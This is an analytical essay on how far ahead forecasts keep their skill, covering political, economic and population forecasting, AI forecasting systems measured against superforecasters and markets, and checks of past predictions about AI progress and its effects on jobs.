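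Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects on which forecasters had a chance of showing skill. They wanted events that happened in at least 5% but less than 25% of cases over 25 years, and did not expect anyone to predict who would be the American president 25 years later. The results therefore show that some political questions can be forecast with skill decades ahead, but not how common such questions are.

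Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think disagreement at that range may have come mostly from random differences in how people turned their judgments into numbers, which averaging cancels. When they extended the error curves beyond the data, border forecasts stopped being better than a constant forecast of 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while the experts' proliferation forecasts stayed better for more than a century. But a constant forecast of 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events, and the curves are based on only three lead times.

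### Risks of war

Long-range forecasts often concern whether something will happen at least once. If its probability is f in every period and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens within T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% risk each year becomes a 63.4% risk over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to check whether people's answers were consistent. Someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for 25, unless they expect the risk to change. The actual answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. Most people whose first answer was 10% or more did not raise their later answers enough. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

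The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose the 1% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a yearly risk of 2% and no risk. The probability over a century is then half of 87%, or about 43%. Two forecasters who agree about next year can therefore disagree widely about the century, even if both calculate correctly.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. A forecaster who had said "never" would have a perfect record so far, so nobody can yet show more skill than that baseline. Both groups put the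 risk at about 30% over 50 years and 40% over the 100 years to 2097.

Ordinary wars are common enough for statistical forecasting. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, a system that issues monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. They also hold prediction competitions and compare the entries with simple baselines such as "no change".

A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat at short lead times because wars tend to continue. Suppose 15 of 100 countries are at war, and each year two wars end and two begin elsewhere. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 96 countries next year but will miss every new war. To do better, a forecaster has to predict which few wars will begin or end. In this example, a country now at war has an 87% chance of being at war next year, a 30% chance in ten years and an 18% chance in twenty, compared with a base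 rate of 15%. Knowing which countries are at war today therefore helps a lot at first but hardly at all after two decades.

### The first year

Tetlock and others ran the Good Judgment Project from 2011 to 2015 for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers predicted world events, mostly one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the project that shows the AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than guessing. Superforecasters, whom the project selected for their top accuracy in earlier rounds, did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before a question closed, both groups were nearly always right.

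Muehlhauser writes that these results, if extrapolated, are at least compatible with a slow decline in superforecasters' accuracy at longer lead times. But the chart covers little more than one year. It may also partly reflect the question format, because questions in forecasting tournaments are often about whether something will happen by a given date.

Suppose forecasters are asked whether an earthquake will happen by a fixed deadline. It has a 0.2% chance of happening on any day, and nobody can predict which day. A year before the deadline, the chance that it happens in time is 52%, and the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). With 30 days left, there is a 49% chance that the earthquake has already happened, in which case the forecaster knows the answer. If it hasn't, the chance that it happens before the deadline is only 6%. The expected score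 falls to 0.03, although the forecaster has not become any better at predicting earthquakes. An accuracy curve built from such questions exaggerates how much better people predict the near future than the distant future.

### Growth and inflation

Economic forecasts avoid some of these problems because statistical offices publish the same quantities regularly and forecasters predict them repeatedly. In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) measured how skill declines with lead time, using the historical average as the baseline. They call the skill horizon the "content horizon". They tested models on American and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004. The simplest models used only a quantity's own past values, and the most complex drew on up to 229 economic series.

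Growth in real GDP from one quarter to the next was predictable only one or two quarters ahead. Even one quarter ahead, the best model for the United States had less than 10% skill. Monthly growth in American industrial production was predictable about a month ahead. But forecasts of inflation still beat the average 36 months ahead, the longest lead time tested, and forecasts of the American budget balance did so 16 quarters ahead.

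Galbraith and Tkacz warn that the inflation result may overstate how far ahead inflation can be predicted. If inflation fluctuates around 8% for 15 years and then around 2% for another 15, the average over the whole period is 5%, which is about three points wrong in almost every year. A forecast that always repeats the latest figure will be far more accurate than that average, even several years ahead, although it can't predict any of the fluctuations. The forecast looks skilful because the baseline mixes two periods, and it fails when inflation moves from one level to the other.

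Economists nevertheless publish growth forecasts for much longer lead times. Half of the American GDP studies in Galbraith and Tkacz's survey extended at least eight quarters ahead, and one extended forty. Weather services, by contrast, rarely issue daily forecasts so far ahead that the forecasts have no skill.

Professional forecasters appear to predict further ahead when the target is growth over a whole calendar year. In *How far ahead can we forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri (2006) studied average forecasts for 18 rich countries from 1989 to 2004. Forecasters first predicted each year's growth 24 months before the year ended, then revised their forecasts every month. The first forecast beat a baseline of "the same growth as the year before" in at most seven countries. In the worst cases, forecasters did not beat that baseline until 10 to 13 months before the end of the year. In general,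 forecasts made more than 18 months before the end of the year had little value.

Part of the difference from the one or two quarters above comes from arithmetic. Annual growth compares the average level of output in one year with the average in the year before, so it depends on growth in seven quarters, three of which fall in the earlier year. Their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If growth in every quarter were independent and equally variable, the three earlier quarters would account for

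(1² + 2² + 3²) ÷ (1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 14 ÷ 44, or 32%,

of the variance in annual growth. Someone who knew those three figures on New Year's Day could therefore have 32% skill without being able to predict a single future quarter. This may also help explain why forecasters received the most useful new information about 13 months before the end of the target year.

Here too, the skill horizon depends on the baseline. It is about a year against the "same growth" baseline, but two years ahead that baseline uses a figure the forecasters do not yet have, because the year before the target year has only just begun. Isiklar and Lahiri also tried the growth rate of two years earlier and a ten-year average. In most cases the forecasters beat both at every lead time, which gives a skill horizon of more than two years.

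Forecasts that use information well should vary less as lead time grows. If their errors are unrelated to the forecasts themselves, then

variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of errors.

As errors grow, forecasts have to stay closer to the average, and forecasts of economic growth do. For Austria, Belgium and Denmark, almost every first forecast was between 2% and 3%, and forecasts changed little over the next six months. Professional forecasters evidently know they can say little about a particular year so far ahead.

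The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth up to five years ahead for almost all of its 190 member countries. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) checked these forecasts for 2004 to 2017. For the median rich country, the typical error was 0.7 percentage points when the IMF forecast the current year in autumn. The error rose to 1.8 points for forecasts made in spring for the following year, then stayed near that level for forecasts two to five years ahead.

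Errors in weather forecasts also level off once the forecasts contain no useful information, so this levelling off doesn't show that the five-year forecasts are accurate. At two to five years, a country's recent average growth was a more accurate predictor than the IMF's forecast in up to half of the countries. The IMF's forecasts also tended to be too optimistic at that range.

These figures leave out 2009, the worst year of the global financial crisis, and years with major natural disasters or cross-border conflicts. Celasun and colleagues considered such events essentially unpredictable and wanted to judge the forecasters' ordinary work. But someone who relies on a forecast cannot know which years a later evaluation will leave out. Severe collapses are also not rare. An earlier IMF analysis counted 58 episodes since the mid-1990s in which a country's output per person fell by at least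 20%.

### Old forecasts and population

Much older forecasts exist for technology, energy and population, but Muehlhauser found it hard to learn anything from them. Many are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts are precise, but the data to check them are missing or inconsistent. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

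Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since no one planned to check their work. Without a baseline, a correct forecast may only mean the question was easy.

A population forecast from 1980 illustrates the last problem. It predicted that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high after twenty years, an excellent result compared with a forecast of "no change". But growth of 55% over 25 years is about 1.8% a year, close to the population's growth rate at the time. Anyone who assumed that this rate would continue would have been about as accurate, so the forecast showed little or no skill against that baseline.

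Population totals are easy to forecast because they change slowly and follow from known facts. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 is already alive, so a forecaster mainly has to estimate how many of them will die or migrate. The number of children in 2050 is harder to forecast, since it depends on the choices of people who are still young or not yet born. Totals for small countries are also harder to forecast than the world total, because migration can change them quickly.

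### Comparing the domains

| Target | Baseline | When skill disappears | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather at one place and moment | Past weather for the season | 16 to 23 days | Buizza and Leutbecher |
| Industrial production, growth in one month (US) | Historical average | About 1 month | Galbraith and Tkacz |
| GDP, growth in one quarter (US and Canada) | Historical average | 1 to 2 quarters | Galbraith and Tkacz |
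| GDP, growth in one year (18 rich countries) | Same growth as the year before | From 10 months to over 24, by country | Isiklar and Lahiri |
| GDP, growth in one year (IMF members) | Recent average growth | By 2 to 5 years in up to half of countries | Celasun and colleagues |
| Inflation (US and Canada) | Historical average | Beyond 36 months, perhaps overstated | Galbraith and Tkacz |
| World events, ordinary forecasters | Guessing | About 1 year | Open Philanthropy |
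| World events, superforecasters | Guessing | Beyond 1 year | Open Philanthropy |
| Border changes and secessions | Base rate | Nearly gone at 25 years | Tetlock and colleagues |
| New nuclear powers | Base rate | Beyond 25 years | Tetlock and colleagues |
| Nuclear weapon used in combat | "Never" | Unknown, as no case has occurred | Tetlock and colleagues |
| World population (one forecast) | Continued growth at the same rate | Little or no skill at 20 years, despite a 4% error | Open Philanthropy |

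All of these are practical limits for outcome forecasts. They depend on the exact target, so the horizon for GDP differs between forecasts of a quarter and forecasts of a year. Borders change much more slowly than the weather, so a longer horizon for borders does not show that political scientists forecast better than meteorologists.

One way to allow for this is to compare each horizon with how long the target normally stays the same. In Tetlock's sample, 23% of borders changed in 25 years, or about 1% a year. At that rate, a border lasts about a century on average, so forecasts of border changes had lost nearly all their skill after a quarter of that time. Weather forecasters do much better by this measure, because weather systems pass in about five days and forecasts keep some skill for several times as long.

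Forecasts of the effects of releasing an AI system could lose accuracy slowly or quickly, depending on the effect. A country's school system tends to change slowly, so "no change" may be a good forecast even ten years ahead. The number of people firms hire in a particular quarter after the release is more like GDP growth, which forecasters have little skill at predicting more than a few months ahead.

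The choice of questions can also completely hide a decline in skill. Suppose the questions are about close elections next month and unlikely inventions in twenty years. If half the elections go each way and 5% of the inventions appear, a forecaster who knows only these base rates gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the elections and 0.05 on the inventions. Accuracy then seems to improve with lead time, although the forecaster has no skill at either. Something similar may have happened on PredictionBook, a site where anyone can record forecasts. Among its roughly 44,000 forecasts, niplav found that those on questions with longer lead times were slightly more accurate, even though accuracy on any single question improved as its deadline approached.

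Better evidence would require a fixed set of questions chosen by both people who doubt long-range forecasting and people who believe in it. Tetlock and colleagues propose that each side nominate questions that are hard for the other. Both would state in advance what results they expect and how far a different result would change their minds. If they began now, the first 25-year results would arrive in 2051.

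## How far ahead AI forecasters see

AI systems now forecast politics, economic data and other world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least over weeks and months. For claims about the distant effects of AI, it matters whether greater intelligence lets forecasters predict further ahead or only makes them more accurate over the periods they can already predict.

Suppose today's facts would let a perfect forecaster explain half the variation in some outcome one year ahead, a quarter two years ahead and an eighth three years ahead. A forecaster who achieves 40% of what is possible would explain 20% one year ahead and 5% three years ahead. If a forecast must explain at least 5% to be useful, a forecaster twice as good could make useful forecasts four years ahead, and a perfect one 4.3 years ahead. But a more intelligent forecaster might also find facts that stay informative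 for longer. If those facts lost a tenth of their predictive value each year instead of half, even the 40% forecaster could make useful forecasts almost 20 years ahead. Intelligence can therefore extend the horizon a long way only if such long-lasting facts exist and other forecasters have missed them. In weather forecasting, AI has so far improved accuracy more than range.

### How an AI forecaster works

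A language model that answers from memory forecasts poorly, because its training data contain nothing about events after a cutoff date. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight recent models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. They scored the answers with the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. Without access to documents, the best model scored 55.

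Developers therefore put the model inside a program that researches the question first. The start-up Cassi AI runs one of the most successful of these programs. It generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Metaculus uses a simpler method for its own test bots. It prompts the model to name the outcome if nothing changes, consider how the question could resolve either way, and give extra weight to the status quo. The program runs this prompt five times and combines the answers.

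Wang and colleagues gave the models a news archive and a web search that screened out pages from after 1 July. Every model improved, by 3.4 points on average. Models that read more pages tended to improve more (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the gain had little to do with how well a model forecast from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without documents, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

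News can also mislead a model. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked models whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. One model answered correctly without news, taking MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications then. When given news, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered incorrectly. Those models date from 2025, but Wang and colleagues still saw newer ones apply correct evidence to the wrong case or rely on unofficial reports over more recent official statements. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

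Combining forecasts cancels some of these errors, as long as the forecasters are good. In a 2026 tournament on Metaculus, teams of two to ten top bots did better than the best bot alone, while a team of all 173 did clearly worse.

### Level with the best people

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-values for a difference in accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show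 it either. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Metaculus compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in a series called FutureEval. For each question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means that where the professionals gave the true outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it 49%. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25 over 99 questions, equivalent to 59.3% against 60%, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

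In the latest results, published on 1 December 2026, the bots were 0.26 points behind, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935) (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). When people and bots competed individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

### Old human scores and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The company argues that these conditions leave out what makes superforecasters good, since trials have found that teams beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts from different dates, and accepts that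 the comparison grows less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

A reader of an earlier ForecastBench update by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single language model with a crowd's median forecast is unfair to the model because the median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

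The market questions raise a separate problem because forecasters saw a recent market price with each one and could copy it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying the price would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's version of the Brier Index on 11 August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters did before it. The institute's own test models averaged about 51 without the price and 68 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

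Cassi and the superforecasters both saw the market price and both scored above it, so copying the price does not explain why Cassi matched them. But copying does mean that most of a high score on market questions comes from the market. About half of these questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd was already nearly certain of the answers. This helps explain how the best systems can score 76 here and only about 58 on the questions set by Wang and colleagues.

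Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. In September 2025 the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. One such success is weak evidence, because if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut rates, their score would have been worse than the market's by 0.15, which would have cancelled the gain from 24 such successes.

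### Accuracy by lead time

These contests provide little evidence about forecasts beyond a few months. The Cassi entry dates from 10 May 2026, so the results announced in mid-July could cover only its forecasts up to ten weeks ahead. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main bot tournament repeats every four months and a smaller one every two weeks. In the spring tournament, bots made forecasts between January and mid-April, and all the questions resolved by the end of May. Wang and colleagues' questions all resolved within about three months.

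A few studies break down AI accuracy by the time left before a question is resolved. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 prediction markets on Kalshi, at five points between each market's opening and closing. The typical market lasted 89 days. The models could search the web but could not see the market price, which served as the baseline. The table gives the skill scores of three of the models, where 0 means as accurate as the market.

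| Model | Just after opening | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

A model's skill relative to the market can fall while its accuracy rises, if the market improves faster, so higher skill at longer horizons does not show that models forecast the distant future better than the near future. Suppose the market's Brier score falls from 0.20 at the opening to 0.02 just before closing, while a model's falls from 0.17 to 0.04. The model's error has shrunk by three quarters, but its skill has dropped from 0.15 to −1. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model can find public information the prices have missed, and that the market later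 absorbs news better than a model that searches only occasionally. Their figures have no confidence intervals.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found, in another contest, that some models outperformed the market at longer lead times, while the market did better near the end. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tested AI agents on 345 questions and found that accuracy generally rose as the resolution date approached. None of these results gives a skill horizon, because they cover little more than the lifetime of a market and do not compare the forecasts with base rates at each lead time.

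Some developers tell the model how its confidence should change with lead time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prompts the model for a probability at each of several dates and tells it that "your uncertainty should INCREASE with forecast horizon". This is sensible for a share price but can be wrong for whether an event will happen by a given date. If something has a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens is 46% within a year and 99.8% within ten years, so the ten-year forecast is much less uncertain.

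### When more capable models forecast worse

Forecasting a quantity, such as the number of measles cases in twenty weeks, is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds no established advantage for language models over specialised models in extending a series of numbers. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that for one kind of series, more capable language models forecast better than less capable ones at short lead times but worse at long ones.

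The researchers first used Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which rival empires grow, fight and sometimes collapse. They paused games between AI players and gave language models a written report on the state of the world. The models then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population at seven later points. Each forecast gave five percentiles for the outcome, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers ranked 28 models by a general index of capability and by forecast accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean the reverse.

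The second test used real records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models received twelve weeks of rising case counts as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to twenty weeks ahead.

| Data | Shortest lead time | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Measles | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

These correlations compare models with one another. Even where the correlation is negative, the weaker models may have no skill against a baseline, so the crossing point (about eight weeks for measles) does not show how far ahead models can forecast with skill.

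Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to accelerating growth that may end. They simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined after a public-health intervention, and found a correlation of −0.62. For series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. To see why acceleration matters, suppose cases grow by 5% a day and then stop growing on day 30, at 4.3 times the starting level. A model that extrapolates the exponential trend is exactly right on day 14, while one that extrapolates in a straight line is about 14% too low. On day 140, the exponential forecast is 926 times the starting level, more than 200 times too high. Because it misses the acceleration, the straight-line forecast is only 8 times the starting level, less than twice the true figure.

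The highest of the five numbers, the 90th percentile, caused most of the damage. Under the scoring rule, the penalty is 0.1 for each case the number is too high and 0.9 for each case it is too low. Suppose one model's 90th percentile is 10,000 cases and another's is 2,000. If 500 people fall ill, the penalties are 950 and 150. If 10,000 fall ill, they are 0 and 7,200. The higher number is the better choice if such large outbreaks happen more than 10% of the time. In the strategy game, the correlation for the 90th percentile alone fell from +0.78 to −0.57 as lead time grew, while the correlation for the lowest number stayed flat. The more capable models raised their upper estimates in line with the growth but didn't change their lower ones.

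The models' measles forecasts were usually too low, although those from the more capable models were too low less often. Sixteen weeks ahead, an average of only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. The more capable models had poor average scores because their overshoots were large, not because they were frequent. Three models had average errors of more than 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best.

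Yes/no scoring does not measure the size of these overshoots. If the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, a forecast centred on 10,000 and one centred on 10 million both give a probability near 100%, and the Brier score penalises them equally if they are wrong. When Merrill and colleagues turned the strategy-game forecasts into yes/no forecasts, the correlation changed from −0.51 to +0.50 for the quantities most prone to decline. The scoring rule should match the decision that the forecast will inform. A health department that will open an emergency ward if cases pass 1,000 would do better with the more capable models, but one that orders supplies in proportion to the upper estimate could lose heavily by over-ordering.

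ForecastBench has used only yes/no questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add numeric questions in autumn 2026. FutureEval already includes numeric questions, and in spring 2026 the bots scored 3.5 points above the professionals on them. That result comes from fewer than 30 questions with short lead times, and few of them probably involved exponential growth, so it does not contradict the measles result.

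Telling the models what the numbers represent sometimes fixes the problem. When the researchers named the country and start date of COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city removed the reversal for house prices before the 2008 crash. For measles, saying that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the correlation at twenty weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. But naming the country did not help at all with hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but still extrapolated the trend to a figure about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue had little effect on the COVID-19 and hyperinflation forecasts.

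The improvement in the COVID-19 forecasts may also come partly from memorization, since a model given the country and date may reproduce what happened next from its training data. That would not help with a new epidemic. Domain knowledge should help most when a trend breaks in a familiar way, as when an epidemic runs out of susceptible people, and least when the timing of the break depends on a political decision.

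Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken in each, so these cases do not show how often such failures occur. The measles and strategy-game samples avoid this problem, but their correlations have wide confidence intervals that only just exclude zero. The models had no search tools, and newer models have since surpassed the most recent one tested, Claude Opus 4.6. Most models used little or no reasoning in the tests on epidemics and prices, but more reasoning may not help, since the reversal in the strategy game was somewhat stronger among models that reasoned before answering.

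Adoption of a new AI product often follows the same kind of curve, in which growth accelerates until a point nobody knows in advance. A more intelligent forecaster may describe the current trend better and still not know when it will end, in which case the extra intelligence does not help it predict further ahead.

### Whether people are already near the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not greatly outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that such people may already be close to the lowest possible error. If so, AI systems should catch up with the best forecasters and then stop improving relative to them.

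The results so far fit this prediction, because the bots have matched the professionals but not clearly beaten them. Wang and colleagues found that five models from different developers finished within about a point of one another, and that the leading models roughly matched the market on the 54 questions with a market price. Different methods tend to reach similar accuracy when they have used up the available information, as in the study of teenagers' grades. But the superforecasters on ForecastBench had 17% less error than the market on 57 questions, so a forecaster that matches a market may still have room to improve.

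The contrary view is that AI forecasters will improve beyond parity. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another claimed to beat the stock market by 25%. Successful traders are more likely to tell such stories than unsuccessful ones. Even if the first result were typical, it would be little evidence of skill at long lead times, because the money had to double about every two weeks, which requires bets that pay off quickly.

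Forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) gives a better argument in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because they can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He also notes that AI forecasters still make errors that look fixable, such as failing to read some web pages, which suggests that they still have considerable room to improve. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the errors that Wang and colleagues recorded support him on this point. Faster research could make AI considerably more accurate on questions that today's documents partly answer, but it would help less with events whose causes do not exist yet.

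If people already forecast almost as well as possible, the bots' score against the professionals should stay around zero while AI continues to improve at other tasks. If parity is only a stage in the bots' improvement, the score should become clearly positive. The score rose from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer 2026, but that change is too small to show which view is right. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions instead of 99 to narrow the margin of error from 3.6 points to one.

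A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would use geopolitical questions and let teams of superforecasters confer, update their forecasts and use AI research tools. Good Judgment has proposed a similar contest, with questions from real decision-makers and several lead times. If AI beat the teams by a wide margin in two or three rounds of such a contest, that would refute the prediction.

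That result would still not settle how far ahead AI can forecast. Systems could beat people easily at one month while both did no better than base rates at three years. To show that intelligence lengthens the horizon, AI forecasts would have to beat the base rate on the same questions as the best human forecasts, at a lead time where the human forecasts no longer do. Researchers cannot test this quickly by giving current models old questions, because the models may have learned the outcomes in training. A three-year contest that began now would end in late 2029, and the systems it tested would by then be three years out of date.

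## How forecasts of AI's effects on society have fared

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. Many are about what AI systems would be able to do, such as how many hard mathematics problems they would solve. Others are about how the use of these systems would affect jobs, schools or elections. A decision about releasing a system depends mainly on forecasts of these effects, but forecasters have kept much better records of their predictions about abilities.

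### What AI systems can do

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

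These four misses are not independent, because a forecaster who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong on all four. The participants were not simply cautious about technology, since they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than forecasts that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend.

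The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since 2025. In October 2026, panel member Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with outcomes. He describes his own forecasts for the first two rows below as higher than most (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
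|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
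| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

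A few forecasters instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a very fast path to superintelligence. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

Forecasts one year ahead can be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. This was easier to predict because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, but they were also close on most of the other tests.

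### What the use of AI does to society

The same 421 people did worse on two questions about AI's place in society. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier, so a forecast of no change would have been at least five times closer.

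Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there have been none. Simply predicting no change would have been just as accurate, so these forecasts are not evidence of skill. Forecasts of a large effect within a stated period would be a better test of skill, and the most famous one is about radiologists.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Both periods have passed. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies.

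Hinton had forecast what AI would be able to do and given advice that assumed an effect on radiologists' jobs. The forecast was partly right. Within a year or so, researchers had a model that outperformed a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays, and regulators have since approved hundreds of tools for reading scans. But most of these tools look for only one or a few conditions, and they often do worse at hospitals whose scans differ from the training data. Radiologists also spend well over half their time on work other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and colleagues. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

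AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this forecast as a miss under the label "Radiologists obsolete", which is stronger than what Hinton said. Following his advice would still have done harm. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a country that stopped training them in 2016 would have had no new ones from 2021, during a shortage.

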